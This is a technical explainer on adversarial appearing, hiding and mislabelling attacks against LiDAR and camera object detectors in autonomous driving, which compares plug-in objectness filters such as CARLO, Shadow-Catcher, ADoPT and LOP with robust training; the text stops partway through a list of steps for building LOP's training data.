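# Plug-in objectness filters for object detectors, compared with adversarial training

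## How detectors are attacked and where a defence can be added

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image or a laser scan and returns a list of boxes, each with a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars, robots and surveillance systems depend on detectors to locate the things around them. Like other neural networks, detectors are vulnerable to adversarial attacks, in which someone alters the input, or the scene in front of the sensor, to make the model report objects that are not there or miss objects that are.

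A detector can be defended in two broad ways. The first leaves the trained detector unchanged and adds a separate module that checks its inputs or outputs. Some of these modules measure objectness, the degree to which a region, or part of one, belongs to a real object of any class. The second way is to train or redesign the detector itself so that attacks affect it less. Which one helps depends mostly on what kind of error the attacker causes and where in the processing it arises.

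### From sensor to boxes

A camera detector passes an image's pixels through a large convolutional network, the backbone, which turns them into feature maps. These are coarser grids in which each cell holds numbers summarising the shapes and textures in one part of the image. Smaller networks called heads then process the cells. In the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), an older model, one head outputs class scores and the other outputs box coordinates. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds SSD to resist attack. Neighbouring cells usually respond to the same object, so the raw output contains far more boxes than there are objects. The detector discards boxes whose confidence falls below a threshold. It then runs non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes the boxes that overlap it heavily, and repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains.

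Some newer detectors skip that last step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes YOLO26, a detector with two heads. The dense head makes predictions at 8,400 locations per image and needs NMS. The default head learns to give each object a single box, returns at most 300 boxes, and needs no NMS. Detectors built on transformers, such as DETR, also do without it. For an add-on module, the final list of boxes, classes and scores is therefore a much more stable interface than anything inside the model.

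LiDAR detectors work from a different kind of data, the point cloud. The sensor fires laser pulses and times the echoes, and the distance to a surface is the speed of light times the round-trip time, divided by two. Each echo becomes a point with three coordinates and an intensity, and the points from one scan form a point cloud. Because the points have no natural order, a preprocessing step first groups them into small cubes (voxels) or vertical columns (pillars), or computes features for each point separately (Xiao, Pan and colleagues, 2023, *Exorcising "Wraith"*). A backbone then produces a feature map. One-stage detectors such as PointPillars predict boxes directly from that map. Two-stage detectors such as PointRCNN and PV-RCNN first propose rough boxes, then refine each one using the features around it.

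In a self-driving car, tracking software links the detector's boxes from one frame to the next, and planning software uses the tracks to decide when to brake or steer. Many cars also combine camera and LiDAR data. Besides feeding the detector, the raw point cloud often fills an occupancy grid, a map of which patches of ground are free to drive on.

### Appearing, hiding and mislabelling

A detector outputs a box and a label for each object, and an attacker can corrupt either. *ODPure* (2026), a paper on backdoors (faulty behaviour that an attacker plants during training), defines three types of attack, and its definitions also apply to attacks on a model that has already been trained. In an appearing attack, the detector outputs a box and a label where there is no object. In a hiding attack, it outputs neither for an object that is present. In a mislabelling attack, the box is right but the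 label is wrong. Other papers call appearing attacks "generation", "fabrication" or "object injection", and hiding attacks "disappearance", "vanishing" or "object removal".

Xiao and colleagues, who study appearing attacks on LiDAR, give two driving examples. On a highway, a forged car directly ahead makes the victim brake to a standstill within seconds, and the driver behind may have no time to react. At a traffic light, a forged car keeps the victim stationary after the signal turns green, and a queue builds up. The forged car has to be close to have this effect, and Xiao and colleagues require a distance of 5 to 10 metres. The attacker may not need special electronics. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used about 60 dollars' worth of roadside mirrors to create a phantom obstacle, which caused a real vehicle running the open-source Autoware driving software to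 make a false emergency stop.

For traffic signs the definition needs one more condition, because a real sign is itself only paint and metal. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) requires that people do not see the object as the target sign. In its user study, 21% of participants took the paper's own attack images for a normal sign, while 68% saw a stop sign in images from a rival method that included the word STOP. The rival method therefore does not meet the condition. The condition is sensible because if people also read a counterfeit as a stop sign, the detector has made no mistake, and no objectness check will help.

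In the standard example of a hiding attack, the car drives into a hazard it has not detected. Yahia and colleagues describe a mirror that diverts laser beams away from a traffic cone marking damaged road, so the car registers a clear path. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, if the LiDAR detector misses an object and LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion, the whole system misses it too, which leads to a planning error and a collision. Camera detectors have the same problem with pedestrians who carry a printed patch. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares defences on this case.

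A clear example of mislabelling is a car recognising a speed-limit sign as a different limit. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that altered speed-limit signs could mislead a commercial car's perception system in real driving conditions. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that very few earlier physical attacks on sign recognition had been tested on commercial vehicles.

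Mislabelling can also be seen as a hiding attack plus an appearing attack, since the detector omits the true object and lists a false one instead. The same is true of translation, the term Guesmi and Shafique (2024) use in *Navigating Threats* for when the detector reports a real object in the wrong position.

Researchers disagree about which attack deserves the most attention. Guesmi and Shafique rate hiding objects as far more dangerous than creating phantoms, because a phantom causes an unnecessary stop while a missed vehicle can cause a fatal collision. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) takes the same view. Xiao and colleagues agree that hiding is more severe but argue that it is less practical, because the attacker must leave a printed object on the road, can hardly choose the victim, and probably gets to use it once. That argument is weaker now, because the survey by Guesmi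 and Shafique lists four attacks from 2023 and 2024 that hide objects with lasers and need no printed object. Phantoms can also cause harm, since an unnecessary stop can lead to a rear-end collision.

### What the attacker knows

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by their knowledge of the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data, architecture and settings. In driving, this could be someone who has studied the detector used in the victim's car, which is easier if the manufacturer took it from an open-source project. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the model, although some can submit inputs and see the outputs. Someone who puts a mirror at a junction and watches whether cars brake is a black-box attacker. The attacker in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) is also black-box, and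 forges a car 5 to 8 metres ahead of the victim without access to the detector. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, for example of the architecture but not the trained weights.

An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. NIST counts this as part of white-box knowledge. For judging add-on modules, it is better to separate knowledge of the defence from knowledge of the detector, because an attacker can know the module thoroughly and the detector not at all. Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) study such an attacker in *MirrorGuard*. Their attacker has no access to the car's software or sensor readings but knows the complete design and every parameter value of a defence against mirror phantoms, and uses this knowledge to choose the mirror's size, angle and position.

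A defence tested only against attackers who didn't know about it may do much worse once its design is public. Zheng and colleagues found that adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence, could get past existing patch defences to a substantial degree.

### Counting the errors

An evaluator judges whether a detector got an object right by comparing the reported box with the true one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. For example, a car seen from above might be a rectangle 4 metres long and 2 metres wide. If the reported box is the right size but 1 metre too far forward, the boxes share 6 square metres and together cover 10, so the IoU is 0.6. If the box is 2 metres too far forward, the IoU falls to 4/12, or 0.33.

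A box is a true positive if its IoU with a real object exceeds a set threshold and its class is correct. Otherwise it is a false positive. A real object without a matching box is a false negative, or miss. At a common threshold of 0.5, the box that is 1 metre out is a true positive, while the box that is 2 metres out is a false positive and the car it was meant for is a miss.

Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose a junction contains ten real objects, all of them cars to keep things simple, and the detector reports nine boxes:

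- Eight boxes match real cars.
- The ninth box is a car that an attacker has forged.
- Two real cars have no box. One stands far away behind a hedge, and an attacker has hidden the other.

Precision is 8/9, about 0.89. Recall is 8/10, or 0.80.

A stricter confidence threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, so average precision (AP) is used to summarise performance across thresholds. Xiao and colleagues use a version that averages eleven precision values, one for each recall level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each value is the best precision the detector achieves at that recall or higher, or zero if it never reaches that recall. If the forged car at the junction has the third-highest confidence of the nine boxes, the best precision is 1 at the first three levels, 8/9 at the next six and 0 at the last two, so AP is 0.76. When a dataset has several classes, evaluators often report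 the mean of the per-class APs (mAP).

Unlike these metrics, the attack success rate (ASR) separates errors caused by an attack from ordinary errors. It is the share of attack attempts that produce the detection error the attacker wanted, so a lower ASR is better for the defender. If an attacker tries to forge a car in 100 scenes and the detector reports the forged car in 40 of them, the ASR is 40%.

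An attack success rate (ASR) means little without the rate for the same detector undefended. In one test, Xiao and colleagues inserted the point clouds of pedestrians into scenes and altered them so that detectors would classify them as vehicles. The attack succeeded in 13.39% of attempts against undefended PointRCNN, and in 3.44% with their module in its best setting. Against undefended PointPillars, it succeeded in only 4.42% of attempts. Comparing only the 3.44% and the 4.42% would suggest that the module had almost no effect.

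Defenders also need to measure clean performance, meaning accuracy on unattacked inputs, since these are most of what a car meets on the road. They should measure the final detections rather than an intermediate step such as locating patches. Zheng and colleagues report that NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet stopped attacks best despite only average accuracy in locating patches.

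### Plug-in modules and robust training

A plug-in module is a defence added to a trained detector without changing the detector's weights. Robust training changes the weights, most commonly through adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs generated during training. Lébé and colleagues take a related approach, changing the network's architecture to limit how much the output of most layers can change for a given change in input.

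Defences are classed as plug-in modules or robust training by whether they change the detector's weights, regardless of where they act. Sequential View Fusion (SVF), a LiDAR defence from 2020, adds a network that attaches a score to every point before the detector receives the cloud. The detector must be retrained from scratch to use these scores, so SVF belongs with robust training, even though the added network resembles a module. By contrast, the local objectness predictor (LOP), a module built by Xiao and colleagues, scores pillars inside each reported box as real or not, and the same trained copy works alongside different detectors.

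Lébé and colleagues fairly object that add-on modules burden the system with extra components and often rely on assumptions about specific attacks, so they may not transfer to new ones. But they make much the same objection to adversarial training, which usually depends on the attack, perturbation size and loss function that the trainer chose. Neither approach has an obvious advantage in generality. They differ more clearly in the access they require. A company that buys a detector as a sealed product cannot retrain it, but can usually add a module before or after it. A company that has the weights can both retrain the detector and add a module, and Xiao and colleagues suggest combining SVF with their own module.

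### Before, beside or after the detector

An input cleaner sits before the detector and removes or replaces suspect data. The camera defence *DisPatch* (2025) replaces adversarial patches with harmless image content, so detectors find people the patches had hidden. Bouferroum and colleagues' MirrorGuard deletes LiDAR points reflected by a mirror. In nine recordings of the real attack, it removed 96.31% of the phantom object's points.

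A defence in the early position, which cleans the point cloud before detection, protects both the occupancy grid and whichever detector the car runs. Phantom points in the grid can stop the car even when the detector labels the object only as "unknown", and deleting a box does not remove those points. However, a bad cleaner damages the data for everything downstream.

An alert module sits beside the detector, gathers its own evidence, and raises an alarm when that evidence conflicts with the detector's output. A thermal camera could do this for mirror phantoms, because a phantom car gives off no heat, although Bouferroum and colleagues point out that this needs extra hardware and works less well with ambient heat, rain or a dirty lens. The module can also raise an alarm when it finds evidence of an object where the detector reports none. The alarm doesn't correct the detector's output, so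 the driving software has to respond, say by slowing down or handing over to a person, and frequent false alarms will quickly make this intolerable.

An output filter, such as LOP, sits after the detector and deletes the boxes it classifies as false. Filters are easy to install, since they need only the list of boxes and the sensor data, and they cannot add false obstacles. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes defences both before detection and between perception and planning, and notes that they rely on the implicit assumption that the defence will work in most cases. But an output filter cannot work against attacks that make the detector miss a real object, because it cannot add the missing box.

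### Why deleting boxes cannot bring back a missed car

In the junction example with ten cars and nine boxes, a perfect filter deletes only the forged car's box. The eight remaining boxes are all correct, so precision rises from 0.89 to 1. Recall stays at 8/10 because the hidden car never had a box for the filter to keep. A filter that also deletes a real car's box still raises precision to 1, but lowers recall to 7/10.

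This holds for every output filter, however clever. Let D be the detector's final list, F the list after filtering, and N the number of real objects. The filter only deletes, so every box in F is also in D. If a box in F matches a real object, that same box was already matching it in D. The number of matched objects therefore cannot grow:

TP(F) ≤ TP(D), and so TP(F)/N ≤ TP(D)/N.

The left side of the second inequality is recall after filtering, and the right side is recall before it. N depends only on the street, so it stays the same throughout.

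Filtering can still improve AP. Removing the forged car makes precision at the junction 1 at all nine recall levels that the detector reaches, which raises AP from 0.76 to 9/11, or 0.82. Filtering cannot raise AP any further while two cars remain undetected.

The argument assumes that the filter works on the final list of detections. A module that deleted candidates before NMS could raise recall, because a forged box with a high score may suppress a weaker box around a real car, and deleting the forged box first would let the weaker one survive. An engineer could also lower the detector's confidence threshold to recover some missed cars and use the filter to remove the additional false boxes, but the gain in recall would then come from the lower threshold.

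Any filter will delete some real objects by mistake. Xiao and colleagues consider this acceptable for two reasons. First, obstacles close to the car matter most for planning, so losing a distant one does limited damage. Second, tracking software keeps an object's track for a while after detections stop. In the system they describe, which runs at 30 frames per second, a new object needs 6 consecutive frames to get a track, while an existing track disappears only after 60 frames without a match. An existing track would thus survive two seconds of wrongful deletion. However, the second reason applies only to objects that already have a track. If the filter rejects a real obstacle from the first frame onwards, no track ever starts, and the effect is the same as that of a hiding attack.

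The table sets out what each position can do at best.

| Attack | Before: clean the input | Beside: raise an alert | After: delete boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearing | Removes the false data, so no box forms | Can flag a box that lacks independent support | Removes the forged box |
| Hiding | Can restore the object if enough of its own data survives | Can flag a missing object, but does not add it to the list | No help |
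| Mislabelling | Can restore the correct label | Can flag a conflict if its evidence includes the class | Removes the wrong label and leaves the object missing |

A low ASR in the bottom-right cell overstates the protection in practice. When Xiao and colleagues tested LOP on mislabelling, they used pedestrian point clouds pasted into the scene, so deleting the false vehicle was the right result. On a real street, a real pedestrian would be at that spot, and the deletion would leave the car's detector with no box there.

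The condition in the "hiding" row also matters. A printed patch covers only part of a person, and the camera still records the rest, which a cleaner can use. But if a mirror turns the laser beams away from a traffic cone, the LiDAR may record few points from the cone or none. A cleaner that only removes suspect points cannot supply the missing ones, so the evidence that the cone exists has to come from another sensor or an earlier scan.

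## Filtering detections with physical rules and motion checks

The simplest output filters check whether each reported box is consistent with the sensor's physics, and they need no trained objectness classifier. A laser beam stops at the first solid surface it meets, so a real car blocks the beams that reach it and leaves an empty region behind it. A forged car consists of a few injected points, so most beams that enter its box pass through and hit the road or a wall behind it.

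According to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, a real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points, while the attack equipment of 2020 could inject at most 200. Detectors still report a fake car from so few points because they don't account for occlusion, the blocking of one object by another. In one experiment, the researchers took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved them to an open spot just ahead of the sensor, where nothing blocked the view of the missing parts. All three detectors tested still reported every car.

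### CARLO: measuring how many beams pass through

CARLO comes from the same paper as SVF but leaves the detector unchanged. It judges each box by one or both of two ratios.

The free-space ratio measures how much of the box is empty air. CARLO divides the box into cells 25 cm on a side and traces each beam from the sensor to the point where it stopped. A cell is free if any beam crossed it, and the ratio is the fraction of cells that are free. A real car's bodywork stops the beams, so its ratio is low. The ratios of real cars from KITTI, a German driving dataset, did not overlap with those of 600 simulated forgeries, even when the boxes were slightly misplaced. However, tracing the beams takes about 100 milliseconds per car, roughly as long as the detector takes to run.

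The penetration ratio is a cheaper substitute that takes about 5 milliseconds. It uses the points in the frustum, the widening wedge of space that starts at the sensor and just encloses the box:

g = points behind the box / (points in front of it + points inside it + points behind it)

Suppose a detector reports a car 6 metres ahead. (The numbers in this example are invented.) The frustum contains 20 points in front of the box, 180 inside it and 800 behind it, so g = 800/1,000 = 0.80. A real car in the same place might give 20, 940 and 40 points, so g would be 0.04.

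The penetration ratio is less reliable than the free-space ratio. When the detector's boxes are slightly off, the penetration ratios for real and forged cars overlap, mainly because of stray points from the ground. CARLO therefore applies two thresholds to the penetration ratio, keeping boxes below the lower one and deleting boxes above the upper one. For boxes in between, it calculates the free-space ratio and compares that with a single threshold, midway between the highest value for real cars and the lowest for forged ones.

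With thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9, the box in the example is undecided. If it measures 4 by 2 by 1.5 metres, it contains 768 cells. If beams crossed 691 of them, the free-space ratio is 0.90, which is above a threshold of 0.8, so CARLO deletes the box. Few boxes need this slow second step, so the average time per car is 8.5 milliseconds.

In the original tests, CARLO reduced the mean ASR from about 80% to 5.5%. Against forgeries with the most points, the ASR fell from over 95% to below 9.5%. The forged cars that CARLO missed mostly had badly fitting boxes, which shifted their ratios into the normal range. The cars that it deleted by mistake were all at least 40 metres away. On clean data, PointPillars' AP on moderately difficult cars rose slightly, from 76.87% to 78.60%, because CARLO also removed some of the detector's own errors, such as a flower bed reported as a vehicle.

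These results depend on the attacker's equipment. The paper concedes that, at the model level, nobody could tell a forgery of around 1,500 well-placed points from a real car. *Leveraging Adverse Weather for Enhanced LiDAR Spoofing in Autonomous Driving* (Capraru, Lupu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a laser attack published in 2023 injected up to 4,200 points per scan, although it needed bulky optics and manual aiming. The gap in point counts that CARLO relies on is therefore no longer guaranteed.

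Later comparisons don't always test the full procedure either. When Xiao and colleagues compared CARLO with LOP, they ran each ratio separately with one fixed threshold.

### Shadow-Catcher: checking the empty region behind an object

CARLO's penetration ratio depends on the number of points behind a box but not on their positions. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) also use the positions. They call the empty region behind an object its 3D shadow, and found one behind 597 of the 607 objects they checked in KITTI scenes.

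For each box, Shadow-Catcher draws lines from the LiDAR past the outermost corners to find the sides of the expected shadow. The length follows from similar triangles:

shadow length = d × h / (H − h)

Here d is the distance to the far side of the object, h is the object's height and H is the height of the LiDAR. For a LiDAR mounted 2 metres up and a car 1.5 metres tall whose far side is 8 metres away, the shadow is 8 × 1.5/0.5 = 24 metres long. The filter examines only the lowest 20 cm of the shadow. Beams passing through a forged car would hit the road there, while overhanging branches and signs are mostly too high to interfere.

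Real shadows contain some stray points, so a rule that demanded complete emptiness would reject many real objects. Shadow-Catcher instead gives each point a weight, which is the product of two numbers. One falls from 1 at the near end of the shadow towards the far end, and the other falls from 1 on the centreline towards the sides. Both fall exponentially. If w is the average weight of the points and m is the smallest weight a point can have, the anomaly score is

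score = (w − m) / (1 − m)

The score is 1 if every point lies on the centreline directly behind the object, and 0 if every point lies in a far corner. Shadow-Catcher treats the shadow as abnormal if the score is above 0.2.

An abnormal shadow may mean that the object is forged, or that it is real and someone has injected points behind it. The second attack would achieve nothing without the filter, but with the filter in place, an attacker could get a real car deleted. Shadow-Catcher therefore also uses a small trained classifier to separate the two cases by the number and density of point clusters in the shadow. Hau and colleagues calculated that an attacker starting from an empty shadow would need at least 200 points to mislead the classifier.

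Hau and colleagues tested the shadow check on forged cars, pedestrians and cyclists 5 to 8 metres ahead, using 200 scenes for each. It recognised 94% of the forgeries but also flagged 6.9% of real objects. The classifier can correct some of these false alarms. Most of them occurred when a larger object stood behind the flagged one and put points in its shadow. Hau and colleagues consider this a minor problem because the larger object would still pass the test, but the flagged object could be a pedestrian standing in front of a parked van.

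Shadow-Catcher has a short range because, beyond about 10 metres, the LiDAR in KITTI records so few ground points that an attacker with 200 points could forge an object with a convincing shadow. Hau and Demetriou later used the same shadows to search for real objects that a detector had missed (*Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, 2022).

### Deleting points at random or by distance

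Two general-purpose methods clean the input by deleting points before detection, without using boxes. Simple random sampling (SRS) keeps a random subset of the point cloud. In the version Xiao and colleagues describe, each point has a 50% chance of being kept. This thins real and forged objects equally, so a 200-point forgery keeps about 100 points. In the tests of CARLO's undefended detectors, slightly more than 60 points were enough for an ASR above 80%.

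Statistical outlier removal (SOR) is more selective. For every point, it calculates the average distance to the k nearest neighbours. It then computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of these averages over the whole cloud, and deletes any point whose average falls outside μ − 1.1σ to μ + 1.1σ. This works well on isolated noise, but a forged car can be a compact cluster with normal spacing, while the points on distant real cars are naturally far apart. SOR may therefore keep the forged points and delete real ones.

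### Checking whether an object has a history

A forged object usually appears suddenly, with no sign of it in earlier scans. A real car 6 metres ahead was almost certainly nearby a tenth of a second earlier, so the previous scans should contain it.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) applies this principle in a check called 3D-TC2. A neural network called MotionNet uses the previous 20 scans to predict the contents of the current one, as a grid seen from above in which each cell has a label such as vehicle, pedestrian or background. 3D-TC2 finds the most common label inside each of the detector's boxes and flags the object if that label differs from the detector's class. A car forged in a single scan is absent from the earlier ones, so MotionNet should label most of its cells as background.

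In tests on nuScenes, a driving dataset recorded with a 32-beam LiDAR, the check caught over 98% of forged cars and ran at about 41 scans per second. It caught only 47% to 57% of forged pedestrians, depending on the detector. It caught 95% of forged cyclists with PointPillars and 46% with SECOND, another LiDAR detector. But the check would probably flag most real cyclists too, because in unattacked scenes MotionNet gave the cyclist label to fewer than 10% of the cells inside the detectors' cyclist boxes.

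In 2023, Cho, Cao and colleagues proposed in *ADoPT* to stop using boxes. They argue that any filter that starts from predicted boxes inherits their errors, since a box may fit its object loosely or appear where there is none, especially when the object is small or distant. CARLO's results support this argument. Its penetration ratios separated real cars from forged ones cleanly when the boxes were correct, but the ratios for the two groups overlapped when the boxes were predicted.

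ADoPT compares the points themselves, in three steps:

1. It estimates how each point moved between one scan and the next. A small neural network, fitted afresh for each pair of scans, finds the motion that best carries one cloud onto the other. A penalty term encourages neighbouring points in a cluster to move together, because otherwise injected points can pull real ones towards them.
2. It uses these motions to carry the points from the last ten scans forward, and combines them into a prediction of the current scan.
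3. It merges the prediction with the new scan and groups nearby points using DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm. It discards every cluster that contains a predicted point, since that object has a history. If enough is left over, ADoPT flags the scan as attacked.

Cho and colleagues compared the three methods on nuScenes. The dense attack injected up to 200 points and the sparse attack up to 64. A false positive is an unattacked scan that the method flagged. The other rows give the percentage of attacked scans that the method caught.

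| Test | CARLO | 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 3D-TC2 with SECOND | ADoPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense attack: forged cars | 48.0% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Dense attack: forged cyclists | 49.4% | 95.0% | 45.8% | 98.3% |
| Dense attack: forged pedestrians | 48.0% | 56.9% | 47.5% | 95.2% |
| Dense attack: false positives | 47.2% | 20.7% | 19.6% | 4.5% |
| Sparse attack: forged cars | 54.4% | 53.5% | 84.2% | 85.4% |
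| Sparse attack: false positives | 47.9% | 16.6% | 16.3% | 9.3% |

ADoPT kept its false positive rate below 10% and its true positive rate above 85% throughout, and its advantage was largest for pedestrians. CARLO did barely better than chance, much worse than in its original tests. The difference in sensors is probably part of the reason. KITTI's LiDAR has 64 beams, twice as many as the one in nuScenes, and thresholds chosen for one may not suit the other.

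ADoPT's figures also somewhat overstate how well it would work on the road. Cho and colleagues tuned the clustering separately for the two attacks, requiring at least 17 points per cluster for the dense attack and 9 for the sparse one, but a real defender wouldn't know which attack to expect. The false positive rate of 4.5% is also still high for a car. At ten scans a second, it means a false alarm about every two seconds on average.

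Speed is a bigger obstacle. ADoPT took 2.1 seconds to reach a decision, or 0.7 seconds in a faster version with about 87% of the original accuracy. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 29 metres in 2.1 seconds, so it will already have braked for a phantom object 5 to 10 metres ahead before ADoPT finishes.

The delay also matters for attacks that last longer than one scan, which neither You and colleagues nor Cho and colleagues tested. If the attacker injects the same car repeatedly, it soon has a history. Cho and colleagues suggest keeping forged points out of the history by deleting them as soon as ADoPT finds them. But at ten scans a second, 21 more scans arrive during the 2.1-second delay, more than enough to fill ADoPT's ten-scan history.

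### Hidden cars, small objects and sudden arrivals

Some real objects look like forgeries under these rules. A nearby car that is mostly hidden behind a van returns few points, just as a forged car does. A rule that required every nearby car to have many points would delete the real car's detection. CARLO mostly avoids this mistake because beams that stop at the van never cross the hidden car's cells, so it doesn't count those cells as free. To do this, it must either trace the beams, which is slow, or use the penetration ratio, which is less reliable.

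Forged pedestrians are harder to filter out than forged cars. In KITTI, the average pedestrian has 206 points and the average car 478, so an attacker with 200 points can produce a pedestrian of normal density. When Hau and colleagues tried CARLO on pedestrians, the penetration ratios of real and forged ones overlapped between 0.5 and 0.8. The free-space ratio didn't distinguish them either, because a pedestrian's box is small and its points fill most of it. The ratio was zero for most pedestrians, whether they had all their points or only 60.

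Motion checks have difficulty with anything that enters view suddenly. A child who runs out from behind a parked van has no history in the previous scans, just like a forged pedestrian. Cho et al. use several past scans partly to tell the two apart, but this can only help if at least one of those scans caught part of the child. Deleting the child's detection would be the worst response. You et al. recommend that the car prioritize avoiding a collision when the check may be wrong, so a motion check is safer as an alert module than as an output filter.

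### Wet roads

Rain weakens the evidence that these defences use. A thin film of water on the road reflects the laser beam away from the sensor like a mirror, so the road returns few points. In *Rain-Reaper* (2024), Capraru, Lupu and colleagues compared scans of wet and dry roads and found over 88% fewer ground points on the wet ones. They also point out that earlier research had largely overlooked the weather.

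This makes forged objects look solid. If a wet road removed 88% of the 800 points behind the box in the earlier example, only 96 would remain, and the penetration ratio would drop from 0.80 to 96/296, or 0.32. CARLO would then keep the forged car without checking its free space. Shadow-Catcher has the same weakness, because empty wet asphalt looks like the shadow of a real object.

Capraru and colleagues confirmed the effect for Shadow-Catcher by inserting simulated cars into real scans. On wet roads, Shadow-Catcher stopped working beyond 10 metres. Hau and colleagues had never claimed a longer range, but the failure matters because a car travelling at 50 km/h on a wet road needs about 24 metres to brake. Shadow-Catcher may also have problems at closer range, since for some objects just over 5 metres away, the shadow region contained almost no points on wet roads, compared with about 300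 on dry ones.

The evidence against the other methods is weaker, because Capraru and colleagues had no complete implementation of CARLO or ADoPT and judged both from their designs. Against motion checks, they point out that the number of points on a car 13 metres away can rise from 50 to 100 as rain eases from 40 to 10 millimetres per hour, and that rainfall can change severalfold within 30 seconds. However, ADoPT's ten scans cover only about one second, and rain rarely changes that much in a second. In their 2026 article, they expect fog, snow and dust to cause similar problems, and call for defences that adjust their thresholds to the weather.

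### From fixed rules to a learned filter

A builder could write exceptions for all these cases, with separate thresholds for pedestrians, wet roads and each model of LiDAR, but the exceptions interact, and each new threshold needs tuning. Xiao and colleagues illustrate the difficulty by plotting distance and point density (the number of points divided by the volume of the box) for 1,000 real and 1,000 forged cars. The density of real cars fell roughly in inverse proportion to distance, while the density of forged cars bore no clear relation to it. The two groups still overlapped, mainly because some real cars were close to the sensor but partly hidden.

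No single cut-off on distance and density can separate the cars in that overlap. The arrangement of the points may still differ, because the visible parts of a partly hidden car have the shape and density of real bodywork. Xiao and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on small parts of real objects, and included each point's distance from the sensor in the inputs so that the classifier could learn the relation between distance and density. Weather remains a problem, though, because a classifier trained only on dry roads may also make errors on wet ones.

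## Training a classifier to score parts of an object

The local objectness predictor (LOP) deletes a reported box if too few of its pillars look like parts of a real object. Xiao and colleagues base it on the premises that forged cars differ from real ones more in their parts than as wholes, and that attackers find it hard to imitate the relation between distance and density in real cars.

### Comparing forged cars with a real one

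Most appearing attacks work by raising the detector's confidence score, which describes the whole object, so an attack might succeed without making every part of the object look real.

To test this, Xiao and colleagues took one real car from KITTI and 1,000 cars forged by three attacks. The first attack injects random points and uses the detector's gradients to raise its confidence. The second designs a small object for 3D printing that the detector mistakes for a car. The third copies the points of partly hidden real cars. Xiao and colleagues moved all the cars to the same position and orientation, then measured how far the forged points lay from the real car.

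One of their two measures was the Chamfer distance, for which they cite Xiang, Qi and Li (2018), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*. For every forged point, it takes the squared distance to the nearest point on the real car, and then averages these values:

D(R, F) = (1/|F|) × Σ min ‖x − y‖²

The sum is over the points y of the forged car F, the minimum is over the points x of the real car R, and |F| is the number of forged points. The other measure uses several nearest neighbours instead of one.

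Xiao and colleagues calculated this distance for each whole forgery (the global distance) and separately for the points in each of its pillars. The average over all the pillars exceeded the global distance for 55.7% of the forgeries, and the average over the worst half of the pillars exceeded it for 87.4%. The other measure gave 54.5% and 87.5%, and the results were similar when they used several other real cars as the reference.

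This is weaker evidence than it looks. The 55.7% is not far above an even split, and the 87.4% is mostly a matter of arithmetic. By the formula above, the global distance is itself an average of the pillar distances, weighted by the number of points in each pillar. Suppose a forgery has four pillars, with these invented values:

| Pillar | Points | Distance (m²) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.02 |
| B | 60 | 0.04 |
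| C | 40 | 0.06 |
| D | 20 | 0.10 |

The global distance is 0.042, the average over the pillars is 0.055, and the average over the worst half of the pillars, C and D, is 0.08. The worst half always averages at least as much as the whole set, so its average will exceed the global distance unless most of the points lie in the worst pillars. Two real cars of different models would probably show the same pattern. A more informative pilot would also have compared real cars with the reference car and checked whether their parts matched it better than the forged parts did.

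Xiao and colleagues cite a 2020 detector that better supports the premise. It can predict an object's class, box and confidence from one small part of the object, so parts do carry a lot of information. The strongest evidence is that LOP removes most forged cars in tests.

### Why a fixed density rule fails

A LiDAR sends out its beams at fixed angles, so they spread apart with distance and fewer of them hit a car that is farther away. Geometrically, doubling the distance to a fully visible surface should cut the number of points on it to about a quarter. Xiao and colleagues also found an inverse relation for real cars, but the number of points fell less steeply with distance.

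Suppose an attacker uses all 200 points that Xiao and colleagues allow. If the forged car's box is 4.0 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, its volume is 10.8 cubic metres and its density is about 19 points per cubic metre. A real, fully visible car at 7 metres might return 2,000 points, or 185 per cubic metre.

If a van hides all but 200 of the real car's points, the real car's density is also 19 at the same distance, and a fixed rule cannot separate it from the forged car. The two cars' points can still be distributed differently across pillars. The real car's 200 points might all lie on one visible corner, with 100 in each of two pillars, which is normal for bodywork at that distance. If the forger spreads 200 points over ten pillars, each has only 20. A classifier that examines one pillar at a time can learn this difference.

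The two premises hold only for some attackers. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of LiDAR attacks, reports that equipment described in 2025 injected 16,000 points using electromagnetic interference. The benchmark simulates forgeries by copying the recorded points of real vehicles into other scenes. If an attacker replays a recording made at the right distance, both the parts and the density will be authentic. LOP would then have little basis for detecting the forgery, because it examines only the points inside each pillar, and the evidence would lie outside the box, for example in a missing shadow.

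### Turning annotated boxes into training data

LOP learns from the same kind of dataset as the detector, a collection of scans in which people have drawn boxes around the real objects. The builder converts each scan into training examples as follows:

1. Divide the ground into squares 1 metre on a side. Each square is the base of a pillar that extends over the full height of the scan.
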